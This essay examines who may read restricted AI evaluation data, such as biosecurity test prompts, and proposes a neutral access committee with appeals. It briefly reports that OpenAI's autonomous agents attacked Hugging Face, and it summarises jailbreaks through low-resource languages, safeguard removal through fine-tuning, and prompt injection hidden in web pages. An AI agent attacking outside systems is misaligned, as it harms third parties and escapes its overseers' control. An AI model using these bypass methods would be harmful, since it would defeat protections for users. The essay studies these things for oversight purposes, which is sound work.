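Gatekeepers could avoid both tests by setting rules about conduct. A safe harbour does this by protecting anyone who reports flaws properly and harms nobody, regardless of employer. But Longpre and colleagues, who wanted to widen access, still used an affiliation test to separate researchers from impostors. In their sketch of a scheme to protect researchers from suspension, the company would ask whether the account belonged to a "recognized academic or research institution".

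### Holding back without a censor

Critics who gain access may also stop criticizing. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argues that the AI advances of the preceding decade came mainly from huge quantities of data and computing power, which a few companies control. Universities that want to study modern AI depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about AI. For example, a professor whose next project runs on a company's computers can work out which topics will cause trouble, and she may drop them before anyone asks her to.

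Whittaker thinks the pressure is sometimes more open. She compares the technology industry with the US military during the Cold War, whose dominance of research funding shaped academic work and led to the punishment of dissenters. In her account, AI companies also punish dissent, and they blunt criticism by "funding and elevating their weakest critics". If she is right, some of what looks like self-censorship is the result of companies choosing mild critics at the outset.

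Some testimony suggests that fear plays a part. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) contrasted safety researchers with connections at the leading laboratories with "less elite folks" who feared losing their accounts. Some may also have worried about their chances of a job at those companies. He gave no figures for how many people had dropped or softened their work. About 350 people signed an open letter asking for the protections that the study proposed, so they were evidently willing to criticise the companies in public. However, signing a letter with hundreds of others is safer than publishing alone that a particular company's test is worthless.

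Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect. They found that 49% of 295 papers on social media had company ties, and fewer than half of those disclosed them. The tied papers were over-represented in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus attention on users. They were scarce in research on how platforms work, where researchers are more likely to find fault with the product. Research on mental health and political behaviour showed neither pattern.

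This pattern could mean that company money and data changed what researchers chose to study, or that companies supported researchers who already preferred the safer subjects. The paper can't establish which, and the remedy depends on the answer. If dependence changes researchers, gatekeepers should grant access that they can't easily revoke, but if companies choose agreeable researchers from the start, someone else should choose them.

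A researcher who relies on a company for access may be less candid, but she has often learned how its systems behave and may spot a fault that a hostile outsider would miss. That knowledge could be worth some loss of candour if the alternative is a critic who misreads the test.

### Hostile readers and the faults they find

Outsiders have found many faults in AI models that the developers had missed, and Longpre and colleagues list dozens of them. One group got past GPT-4's safeguards with prompts in languages that have little training data. Others showed that customers could remove a model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service, which lets them train the model further on their own examples.

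The list shows the value of outside testing, but not of hostile testing in particular. Many of the people on it were academics with no quarrel with the company, and nobody compared friendly and hostile testers on the same system. Hostile testers may also raise more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. A gatekeeper could reasonably reply that she needs a varied group of competent testers and has no special need for hostile ones.

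The best answer to her is probably that hostile readers look for different faults. Friendly testers tend to look for faults the company can fix, which are the kind bounties reward. For problems outside the listed categories of its public bounty, OpenAI asks for flaws that come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A critic who thinks a reassuring score is meaningless because the test measures the wrong thing has no such step to offer. Whittaker similarly argues that bounties for finding bias in AI systems treat discrimination as a fault in the code and leave out scholars without computer-science training.

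### From models to test questions

Whether any of this carries over to restricted evaluation data depends on how the data differ from a model.

For vetting to filter out critics, the gatekeeper must have something to lose from what an applicant might find. A developer that controls access to its own test clearly does. A non-profit that wrote the test has its reputation at stake, and perhaps its relationship with developers who help fund it, but it has no product that a bad result could hurt. Evidence from AI companies is therefore a better guide to how developers handle access requests than to how a non-profit like SecureBio would handle a request for its BioTIER prompts.

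For a gatekeeper to discourage criticism, the reader must also need continued access. A researcher who uses a company's model every day depends on an account that the company can close overnight. Someone who has received a file of test questions already has most of what she wanted, and the gatekeeper's only remaining leverage is the contract. She will feel more pressure to be polite if the test is regularly updated or if she can only read it in the gatekeeper's secure room.

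In one respect the argument is stronger for test questions than for chatbots. A rejected critic can still use the public version of a chatbot, but the test questions have no public version.

Refusals are harder to interpret when the data is dangerous, however. Caution is a good explanation for refusing almost everyone a file on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas a company that keeps a researcher away from a chatbot with millions of users can't plausibly be keeping it out of dangerous hands. Judging conduct afterwards, as safe harbours do, is also much less useful when a leak can't be undone.

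To find out whether a gatekeeper is filtering out critics, one would compare applicants who have similar credentials and projects but different published opinions. In the invented example, if most critics work at universities, an impartial gatekeeper admits 36 of them. If she admits only 18 but still admits all 54 friendly applicants with institutional affiliations, the affiliation test can't explain the gap.

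## The case for a neutral committee and a right of appeal

Someone can accept that certain test questions must stay secret and still object to letting the company under test, or the people who wrote the test, choose who reads them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes a related complaint that Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, made at a workshop on outside evaluation: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company that also picks the outside readers has another way to influence the result.

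Supporters of a neutral access committee want to take decisions about who gets restricted evaluation data away from companies and let refused applicants appeal. Either reform could be adopted alone, since a company could keep the decision but be subject to appeals, or a committee could decide with no right of appeal.

### Delegated approval

Longpre and colleagues proposed both reforms in their 2024 safe-harbour study, which is about access to AI models, not test data. They wanted developers to let universities, government bodies or civil-society groups approve researchers. Each organisation would give access to people in its own network and take responsibility for any misuse, which the developer could trace through the organisation's access keys. They suggested testing this through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that already distributes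 AI developers' computing credits to researchers.

Developers would keep considerable control under this plan. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company might choose only a handful of partners, or leave out the more critical organisations. They propose letting NAIRR help choose the partners, and including foreign universities and non-profits such as EleutherAI. Someone must still choose the organisations that select researchers, but outsiders can monitor a short list of organisations much more easily than thousands of private decisions about individuals.

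Some companies won't let anyone else decide which researchers to approve. Longpre and colleagues ask these companies to publish their criteria, reply by a deadline, give reasons and let suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer and within about 30 days. The company could also ask the heads of the researcher's department whether the institution supports the work. This check is meant to stop impostors and probably would stop most of them, but it wouldn't help Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, because he listed no institution.

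The plan needs some changes before it would suit restricted evaluation data. A company can revoke an access key when it notices misuse, but it can't take back a copied answer key, so most appeals over test data have to come before the applicant has read any of it. The reviewer therefore has no conduct to judge and must estimate what the applicant would do.

### A public gatekeeper with secret rules

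A government office looks like a natural choice for a neutral gatekeeper, since it has no AI model to sell. The United States tried something close to this in June 2026, again with models rather than test data, when an executive order told federal agencies to draw up a voluntary framework with AI developers. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a non-profit, describes the terms. Developers would give the government exclusive access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days, and "trusted partners" would then get it before the public. The order also called for a classified benchmarking process to determine which models are powerful enough to be covered. The questions in such a benchmark would be among the most tightly restricted evaluation data.

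After a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 model worldwide on 12 June, only organisations that government agencies had put on a list of trusted partners regained access at first. Protect Democracy alleges that the government has published neither the list nor its selection criteria, and that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

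The White House finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had previewed it for selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

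Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access, but not for the classified benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). He said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

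According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold test questions, but not the rules for choosing partners. The government gave further grounds on 30 October, when it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog's summary of the government's letter, says that 28 of the records identify trusted partners to AI companies. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists and that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

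Those grounds partly justify withholding the names. A published list would show hackers which organisations to attack if they wanted an unreleased model, and companies do keep their customer lists private. Publishing the selection criteria would reveal no customers, but the government is also withholding the seven-page framework that probably contains them. If the customer lists came from the AI developers, as the wording suggests, the government was choosing among people who already did business with them, so a critic who buys nothing from a developer would not have been on the list.

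Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November, and much of the rest is one side's allegation. But the government does not dispute that it is keeping the framework secret, so putting a public body in charge doesn't guarantee that applicants will learn the rules.

### A committee for restricted evaluation data

A neutral access committee could have five members: a specialist in the hazard (a virologist for a test about viruses), an expert on building and checking tests, a data-security expert, an editor who has handled sensitive material, and a chair from another field. Members who work for or take money from the test's owner, its sponsors or the developer being tested could not vote on requests for that test. An outside body such as a national science academy would appoint the members for fixed terms, so that nobody could remove them for an unwelcome decision.

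Developers are the obvious funders, because they have the money and benefit from tests that the public believes. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with first contributions from the Frontier Model Forum, because charitable funding is unpredictable and too small. Kalkar and colleagues also treat separating funders from evaluators as a distinct problem, which includes how to collect and distribute the money. The proposed fund would pay for assessments, but it could also cover the cost of deciding who may read them. Companies could stop contributing after a decision they disliked, so the committee should hold two or three years' costs in reserve.

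The committee would publish its criteria. An applicant would prove her identity, say what she wants to find out, show that she can understand the material, and declare whether she works for a company that trains AI models. She could show competence through a degree, past work or a short interview. The criteria would also list what doesn't count, including her employer's prestige, her published opinions and the chance that her findings will embarrass someone. Longpre and colleagues similarly ask developers to promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may go against the company's interests.

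An applicant without an institution needs someone else to do what an employer would do. The committee would take legal responsibility for her, which no one does for freelancers in the British scheme for government data. It would also train her, give her a secure room to work in, sign the access agreement with the data's owner, and arrange an ethics review if her project needed one.

The committee would divide each test into parts by level of hazard and offer each applicant the fullest access it considered safe for every part, so applicants would not all get the same access.

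| Material | What an approved reader gets | What she must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Mild questions, secret only to keep scores valid | A copy to take away | Proof of identity, and a promise not to post the questions or train models on them |
| Questions and answers with some hazardous detail | The full text in a secure room, where staff check her notes before she leaves | The above, plus a stated purpose, evidence of competence and a background check |
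| The few answers that could help cause a catastrophe | No text, but a report from a cleared expert who carries out her checks for her | Written instructions for the expert |

The arrangement in the bottom row would let people criticise material they should never see. It works only for faults the critic can describe in advance, such as wrong answers or ambiguous wording, and she may miss others she would have noticed by reading the material.

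The committee would have 30 days to decide. If it missed the deadline, the request would go straight to the appeal panel, because automatic approval would be reckless with hazardous data and automatic refusal would reward the committee for delay. The committee would explain each refusal in writing, stating which criterion the applicant failed and what she could do to meet it. Occasionally the full reason would be hazardous to disclose. For example, telling her that question 214 contains a missing step would show her where to look. In such cases, the committee would tell her only the criterion and give the panel the full reason.

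Appeals would go to three people who took no part in the first decision and who would have clearance to read the test. Without that clearance, they would have to rely on the committee's judgment of how dangerous the test is, which may be what the applicant disputes.

Appeals can also let in the wrong people. Suppose the committee refuses 100 applicants, 10 of them mistakenly, and all 100 appeal. A panel that judges correctly 90% of the time will admit nine of the 10 good applicants but also nine of the 90 rightly refused, so half the successful appeals would be mistakes. That hardly matters if the questions are mild, but it could matter a great deal if they contain hazardous detail. A successful appeal at that level should therefore give access only in the secure room, never a copy of the file.

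Every year the committee would publish how many people started an application, how many finished it, how many received access, how many were turned away and how many appealed, and how long each stage took. It would break the figures down by type of applicant and level of hazard. The number of abandoned forms would give a rough idea of how many people the process deters, but it would leave out anyone deterred before opening the form. With only a few applicants a year, the committee might have to combine several years' figures to avoid identifying anyone.

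### A reporter appeals

Suppose the freelance reporter with a biology degree applies to this committee. A company says its model got 150 of a test's 400 questions right (37.5%) and that it would add safeguards at 40%. She suspects some correct answers were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, so she asks for the questions, the key and the model's answers.

The committee refuses on day 25 because she has nowhere secure to keep the material. She appeals and offers to read it in the committee's room. The panel goes through the test and finds 300 mild questions, 86 with some hazardous detail and 14 with answers that no outsider should have. On day 50 it gives her a copy of the 300 and lets her read the 86 in the room, but upholds the refusal for the other 14.

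In the 386 questions she can read, she finds nine correct answers that the key marks as wrong. She also looks for wrong answers that the key accepts, which would lower the score once corrected, and finds none. The model's score rises to 159, or 39.75%, which is still below the company's line. For the last 14 questions, she sends instructions to a cleared virologist, who answers each one before looking at the key and then compares the model's answers with his own and the key's. He finds three more correct answers that the key rejects and no wrong answers that it accepts, which brings the score to 162, or 40.5%.

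Before she publishes, the committee has 10 days to remove hazardous wording. It can't change her conclusion that the company should have added safeguards under its own rule. She quotes two of the mild questions in full, with the owner's agreement, and the owner drops them from the test because they are now public. The company replies that the result depends on one virologist's opinion about three questions. That's a fair point, and the committee can ask a second virologist to repeat the check.

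### Cost, delay and scarce experts

A committee with staff, a secure room and paid experts might cost $600,000 a year. Suppose, as before, that a careful outside reading is worth $50,000. If the questions are mild and another reader adds almost no risk, the committee would pay for itself by admitting 12 good readers a year whom the owners would have refused or deterred. If each extra reader also brought $25,000 in expected harm, it would need to admit 24. A small test maker is unlikely to receive that many applications, so the committee makes sense only if many test makers share it.

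Nobody knows whether vetting wrongly excludes even a dozen people a year. A first step would be to leave approvals with the owners and set up only the appeal panel. That would save most of the money and begin to show how often owners refuse people for bad reasons. It wouldn't help people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

An applicant who had to appeal could wait two months before reading any of the data. Protect Democracy says that leading developers have been releasing new models every few weeks or months, so a critic's findings about a model might appear after its successor is released. The delay matters less for criticism of the test itself, because evaluators often use the same questions on one model after another. The committee could clear readers in advance, for several years at a time, and then check only the purpose of each new project.

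Finding experts may be harder than finding money. Few people understand both dangerous pathogens and how to build tests, and some of them have worked for AI developers. Requiring the panel's members to have government security clearance would reduce the number further and let a government influence appeals by deciding whom to clear. The committee could rely on its own background checks for everything except officially classified material. It could also take advice from experts with company ties, as long as they declared those ties and didn't vote.

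### Leaks, capture and unwilling owners

Longpre and colleagues propose holding partner organisations responsible for misuse. This gives partners a reason to be careful, but also a reason to reject unusual applicants, because a leak could ruin a partner and it would gain nothing from a brilliant critique by someone it admitted. Partners might well start requiring applicants to hold university posts, which would bring back the affiliation test.

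A better arrangement would make the reader liable if she broke her agreement and the committee liable only if it ignored its own procedures. The pooled fund could buy insurance for ordinary losses, such as the cost of replacing a leaked test. No insurer would cover a pandemic, so the committee would have to protect the most dangerous answers by letting almost nobody see them.

Committees can also lose their independence, for instance if a government replaces their staff. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the White House had ousted two leaders of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and that the centre had been blocked from publishing its assessments. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated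 against AI companies that set limits on how their technology could be used. If these accounts are right, a critic of the government might have as much to fear from a public gatekeeper as a critic of OpenAI would from OpenAI.

Fixed terms and cash reserves offer some protection against that kind of pressure, but less against familiarity. Committee members would deal with the same test owners regularly and meet most critics only once, so they might come to see a request for access as a nuisance to people they like. Turnover among the members would help, and so would the yearly figures, if someone outside the committee read them.

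An owner who wrote the test questions may refuse to take part. A committee she never agreed to can only advise her. If the law forced her to share the questions, she might write fewer tests or stop telling people they exist. Joining would probably have to be voluntary, with pressure from those who rely on the scores. A funder could make joining a condition of a grant, and a government could give less weight to a score if no outsider had been able to check the test.

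The case for pressing a test's owner is strongest when a company publicly cites the test as evidence that its model is safe. It is weak when engineers use a private test to find bugs and nobody else relies on the result.

An owner who did join should still be able to challenge an approval before the reader gets the data, by giving the appeal panel a specific reason to expect misuse. Refused applicants have reason to point out the committee's mistaken refusals but not its mistaken approvals.

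## What the published access rules say and whom they admit

The people who write a restricted test usually decide who else may read it, and their whole access policy can be one sentence at the end of a paper. The exact wording matters because a refused applicant has little else to cite when contesting the decision.

### Tests of biological knowledge

Marshall and colleagues restrict the BioTIER prompts to organisations with a record in AI safety research, and they want requests to be for "legitimate model evaluation". SecureBio's announcement of the test, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, offers access to "AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers". A virologist at a university without that record doesn't meet the paper's criteria, but she could qualify under the announcement if SecureBio can verify her. A new AI company that has done no safety research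 also doesn't meet the paper's criteria, but it could qualify under the announcement as a developer. The difference is probably unintended, but an applicant can't tell from the two documents which rule SecureBio applies.

The paper's rule covers all 542 prompts. Marshall and colleagues class 249 of them as touching on potentially catastrophic information and 149 as research with both good and harmful uses. They think AI models should answer the other 144 for anyone who asks, yet reading only those 144 requires meeting the same condition as reading the full set. Contamination could justify some secrecy even for these harmless prompts, since a developer could train its model on them to make it look less over-cautious. But both versions of the rule favour developers over most other people.

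The remaining 398 prompts could reveal where models are weak, which is a reason to keep them secret even though BioTIER has no answer key. It doesn't need one because it only records whether a model gives a substantive answer. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered every prompt in one dangerous theme, which the paper identifies only by a code. Someone with the full set could work out the theme by trying the prompts.

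Marshall and colleagues say intent is hard to verify, but they are discussing which scientists should get sensitive answers from AI models, not who should get their dataset. SecureBio faces the same problem whenever a stranger emails to ask for the prompts.

Zhu and colleagues give much more detail about access to BioDisclose. They plan to publish the scoring rubric, the analysis code, cleaned-up descriptions of all 24 scenarios and redacted prompt templates. They also sort the AI models' answers by severity to decide what to release. Refusals and purely conceptual answers can generally be released after a routine check, answers with some technical detail may be redacted, and complete procedures are kept out of the public release. They report that about 64% of the 2,400 answers belong to the most open group and about 2% to the most closed. The access restrictions therefore matter most for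 the unredacted prompts and the third of the answers in between.

Zhu and colleagues ask applicants for the restricted material to state their research purpose, how they will use and protect the data, and their "relevant institutional affiliation". They accept auditing as a purpose and say they want to preserve independent scrutiny. However, they promise only that the materials "may be provided", and they don't say who decides or how a refused applicant could appeal. They may also limit applicants to the smallest part of the data that their project needs, which is awkward for auditors because they can't easily say which prompts they need until they have seen where the faults are.

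*BioSecBench-Refusal* publishes two of its 107 tasks and describes withholding the other 105 as consistent with accepted practice in biosecurity research. It gives no criteria for access and no procedure for requesting it, only email addresses for correspondence. Even if the two public tasks were enough for a critic to judge the test, she would have no published standard to meet if she wanted the others. Of the 107 tasks, 61 adapt analyses from published papers and 46 are invented scenarios with a hidden hazard, and the paper gives no access criteria for either kind.

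According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, data from the Virology Capabilities Test is available to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers who work on the safety of AI in biology. SecureBio developed the test's 322 questions with support from the Forum, an industry group. The Forum also supported a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which was still awaiting an information-hazard review when the post appeared.

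SecureBio's least restrictive access rules cover the collection of biology papers for WMDP unlearning experiments, not test questions. Under its published rules, SecureBio restricts BioTIER to established organisations but will consider a request for the papers from someone with no employer, because the request form accepts "N/A" as an affiliation. The papers may seem less sensitive because many of them are presumably available elsewhere.

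Some data isn't available to any applicant. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks for each of its evaluations and doesn't share these sets with any outside body. When it runs private tests for AI companies, it doesn't give them the solutions. It has promised to state which of its evaluations are private, shared with collaborators or public, which would at least tell critics what they could ask for.

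### Chemistry and computer security

*ChemGuard-MS* (2026), which describes a system for screening chemical requests to AI models, sets out a more formal access procedure. Researchers log in to Zenodo, an online archive, and state their institutional affiliation and intended analysis. Each request is reviewed individually, with a target of replying within 30 working days. Some applicants also need their institution's approval.

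Approved critics still wouldn't get the most hazardous material. The archive leaves out the templates for evading safeguards and the raw questions and answers about carrying out dangerous chemical work, though it documents what is missing. Critics could examine the labels and results, but not the most sensitive exchanges behind them. The code is also restricted, but its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone who has the code pass it on, so an approved reader could lawfully publish it unless she had agreed not to.

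Computer security evaluators may worry about exposing a particular target. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tests AI on vulnerabilities that are not public. Its public release contains anonymised outcomes and aggregate analyses, but leaves out the private targets, the instructions for attacking them, the repairs and the full records of what the AI agents did.

Another approach is to run the test for outsiders without showing it to them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The organisers give participating AI companies the complete attack data on their own models and on models anyone can download. British and American government institutes get all the data. The public gets the testing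 software and a sample of the attacks on downloadable models, and anyone may ask for an evaluation on the full set. This works well for a developer who wants a score, but less well for a critic who thinks the attacks are badly chosen, because she can't read most of them.

The clearest affiliation requirement applies to malicious software rather than to a test of AI capabilities. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) studies harmful "skills", add-ons that people install to extend what an AI agent can do. To get the full samples, a researcher must give an institutional affiliation and a verifiable academic or industry security email address, describe her research and promise not to redistribute them. The authors review the requests themselves. An excluded researcher can still use their released detection software to search the public registries for new samples, but she couldn't recreate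 a set of expert-written test questions that way.

Access rules can be much simpler when the only stated concern is keeping test answers out of AI training data. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a test that accompanies software for retrieving virus sequences. Its authors withhold the full test for this reason. They invite interested researchers to contact them and don't mention affiliation.

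### Four applicants

Suppose four people ask for each dataset because they want to check whether it is sound. Each has the right expertise for the data she requests:

- The unaffiliated researcher left a government laboratory and now works alone. She has published on AI safety and on biosecurity.
- The journalist is a staff science reporter at a national newspaper, so she has an employer to name.
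- The lecturer does biosecurity research at a little-known university that has never worked on AI safety.
- The professor belongs to a well-known AI safety centre and has published harsh criticism of the people who made the dataset.

In the table, "out" means that the rule, read in its ordinary sense, excludes the applicant. "May apply" means that she meets the stated conditions but the gatekeeper could still refuse her. "Unclear" means that the conditions are vague or missing.

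| Data and rule | Unaffiliated researcher | Journalist | Lecturer | Hostile professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, as the paper words it | Out | Out | Out | May apply |
| BioTIER, as SecureBio's announcement words it | Unclear | Out | May apply | May apply |
| BioDisclose | Unclear | Unclear | May apply | May apply |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Out | Out | May apply | May apply |
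| ChemGuard-MS | Unclear | Unclear | May apply | May apply |
| VirBench | May apply | Unclear | May apply | May apply |
| WMDP papers (not test questions) | May apply | May apply | May apply | May apply |
| Malicious agent skills (not test questions) | Out | Out | May apply | May apply |

Four of the nine rules exclude the journalist, three exclude the unaffiliated researcher, one excludes the lecturer and none excludes the professor. These datasets are too few and too varied to give a reliable exclusion rate. The counts also rest on a literal reading of the rules, and a gatekeeper who offers data to academics could still make an exception for someone else.

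The lecturer fails only the BioTIER paper's track-record test, which is based on her university's history rather than her own. Most of the other rules require an institution, but not a famous one. SecureBio could fix much of this by offering the data to "people or organizations with a track record in AI safety or biosecurity research". That would let both the lecturer and the unaffiliated researcher apply without removing any check on how they planned to use the prompts.

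For unaffiliated researchers, much depends on whether leaving the affiliation blank disqualifies a request. Zhu and colleagues say that requests "should specify" a relevant affiliation, which could be a firm condition or an item on a form. *ChemGuard-MS* has the same ambiguity. An applicant without an employer may reasonably read either rule as a refusal and give up, even if the people who control access would have considered her. A line telling independent researchers how to apply would be easy to add.

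It is harder to tell whether the rules would admit the professor. No rule bars her for her opinions or requires gatekeepers to ignore them. Phrases such as "reasonable request" and "bona fide researchers" give gatekeepers wide discretion. Zhu and colleagues would release an item if its scientific value for evaluation or auditing outweighed the added risk of misuse. If they make that decision themselves, they could have to judge the scientific value of a critique of their own work. They might do so fairly, but if they didn't, the professor couldn't show it from the published rules.

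### Where journalists stand

The journalist has the worst chance of getting access because few of these gatekeepers seem to have considered that a reporter might apply. They mostly offer data to researchers, developers and regulators. SecureBio also wants "legitimate model evaluation", which doesn't fit her purpose well because she wants to check a company's claim or the quality of the test, not evaluate a model herself.

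She has a better case with BioDisclose, because auditing is an accepted purpose and she can name an employer. The gatekeeper would still have to decide whether a newspaper counts as a "relevant" institution. If admitted, she would have to agree not to reproduce sensitive content in public, so she might have to describe a badly written prompt in general terms. A six-week wait for ChemGuard-MS would make it impractical for most news stories, though perhaps not for a long investigation.

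Gatekeepers have a reason to hesitate to admit reporters, since a reporter may need to show her evidence to an editor and a lawyer before she publishes. That is a reason to settle in advance who at the newspaper may see the data and what she may quote, but it doesn't show that reporters are more likely than scientists to break an agreement.

She could also work with a scientist who has access. The WMDP form lets applicants list collaborators, so a scientist could name her there. BioDisclose's terms forbid sharing the restricted prompts, but they would let a scientist tell her what was wrong with them without revealing anything dangerous. That might be enough, since most reporters would need an expert to tell them whether a virology prompt made sense.

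The arrangement works only if some of the scientists given access are independent of the test's makers. Under the BioTIER paper's wording, the reporter couldn't consult the unaffiliated researcher or the lecturer. She would need someone like the hostile professor, who might not be approved, or a scientist at another established AI safety organisation, who might want to stay on good terms with SecureBio. Excluding journalists therefore does more harm when the same rule excludes the outside experts they would consult.

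### From an award to usable access

Approved applicants may still be unable to start work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined this problem in programmes that give academics access to AI models and computing power, but not test data. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026, ten of which met the study's criteria. AI developers ran six of the ten, a public agency ran one, and universities or consortia ran three.

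Two AI-assisted reviews then classified the ten programmes separately, using the same written instructions. Both found a hard filter on the type of institution in the same five programmes. Lavinda had expected many hidden prerequisites, meaning steps that the eligibility rules don't mention and that a researcher can't complete alone. Each review found only three, although the reviews differed on where one belonged. The definition was strict, so informal obstacles would not have counted.

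The terms were much vaguer about what happens after an award. In eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the review, they did not clearly show that a researcher could begin her intended work without further action by her institution. Because that count includes programmes whose terms were merely ambiguous, and the two reviews agreed on only five of the ten, it is better evidence of unclear rules than of actual obstacles.

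An AI provider awarded Lavinda's research team a workspace with 25 seats. The university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products, so Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or otherwise unrestricted research information. The university issued an automated ticket but had sent no substantive reply eighteen days later, and it still hadn't answered when the paper came out. An affiliation may qualify a researcher for a provider's access but also make her wait for her employer's approval, a delay that a freelancer would avoid.

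One case can't show how common such delays are, and Lavinda was both the author and the person waiting. The sample is small and mostly American. The two reviews may also have made the same mistakes, since both relied on AI.

Lavinda's selection criteria limit the findings further. Each programme had to name academic or non-profit researchers as eligible or as its target group, so the study provides little evidence about how journalists fare. Each also had to publish its terms without requiring a login, a non-disclosure agreement or a call to a sales team. This excluded the most secretive programmes, which helps explain why the admission rules looked clear. An arrangement as bare as the one for BioSecBench-Refusal would not have qualified.

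A similar delay could affect restricted evaluation data. A university might want to review the plan for protecting BioDisclose's prompts, and ChemGuard-MS already requires institutional approval in some cases. But a file that one person reads on an offline computer should need less review than an online service for 25 people.

### No count of refusals

None of the access documents for these datasets reports how many people applied, how many were accepted or whether anyone complained. This omission is weak evidence about whether the vetting is fair or has been used to keep out critics. Authors normally write the access statement before outsiders can apply, so it couldn't record a refusal. Several of the datasets are also only a few months old, and some may have had hardly any requests. The published rules show only whom a gatekeeper could reject without breaking them.

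Even published figures might reveal little for a single dataset. A gatekeeper who tended to refuse a quarter of unaffiliated researchers would still have about a 6% chance of approving ten in a row. Combining the figures for several datasets would help, and SecureBio is well placed to do this because it has made more than one.

Four real people in positions like those of the invented applicants could produce some evidence by sending similar proposals to the same gatekeepers and publishing the replies and response times. They should have real projects and use their own names, since fake requests for hazardous data would give gatekeepers a good reason to become stricter.

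## What happens when developers or sponsors control access

Evaluators invited by a company publish their findings and, increasingly, the conditions under which they worked. Those conditions show how a developer can limit a critic it has already chosen. They show much less about the researchers it didn't choose, because a request for a test that gets no reply leaves no public record.

Most of this evidence concerns access to AI models and companies' internal records. Two cases involve restricted evaluation data: the internal safety tests that OpenAI has agreed to show to an outside laboratory, and FrontierMath, a set of secret mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for.

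### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations: METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses their inner workings.

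Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluators get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a narrower arrangement than the September promise. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

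OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request an official statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but Von Arx may still be right, because an outsider can have many sensitive files and not know which others to ask for. A chance remark from an engineer may be the only way to find out.

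Tomek Korbak, one of the sharpest critics, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the company later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. A reader might discount his criticism because of that history, but Transluce, which has agreed to take part, also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

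### What Transluce agreed to

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine some of the non-public tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and other misbehaviour in its models. They will also read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. An independent critic of a restricted test would want roughly this kind of access.

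OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Opinions are not listed as grounds for screening, though OpenAI could presumably cite confidentiality to reject someone who often talks to reporters. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. None of the test makers whose access rules appear above has published a similar record of refusals for any applicant.

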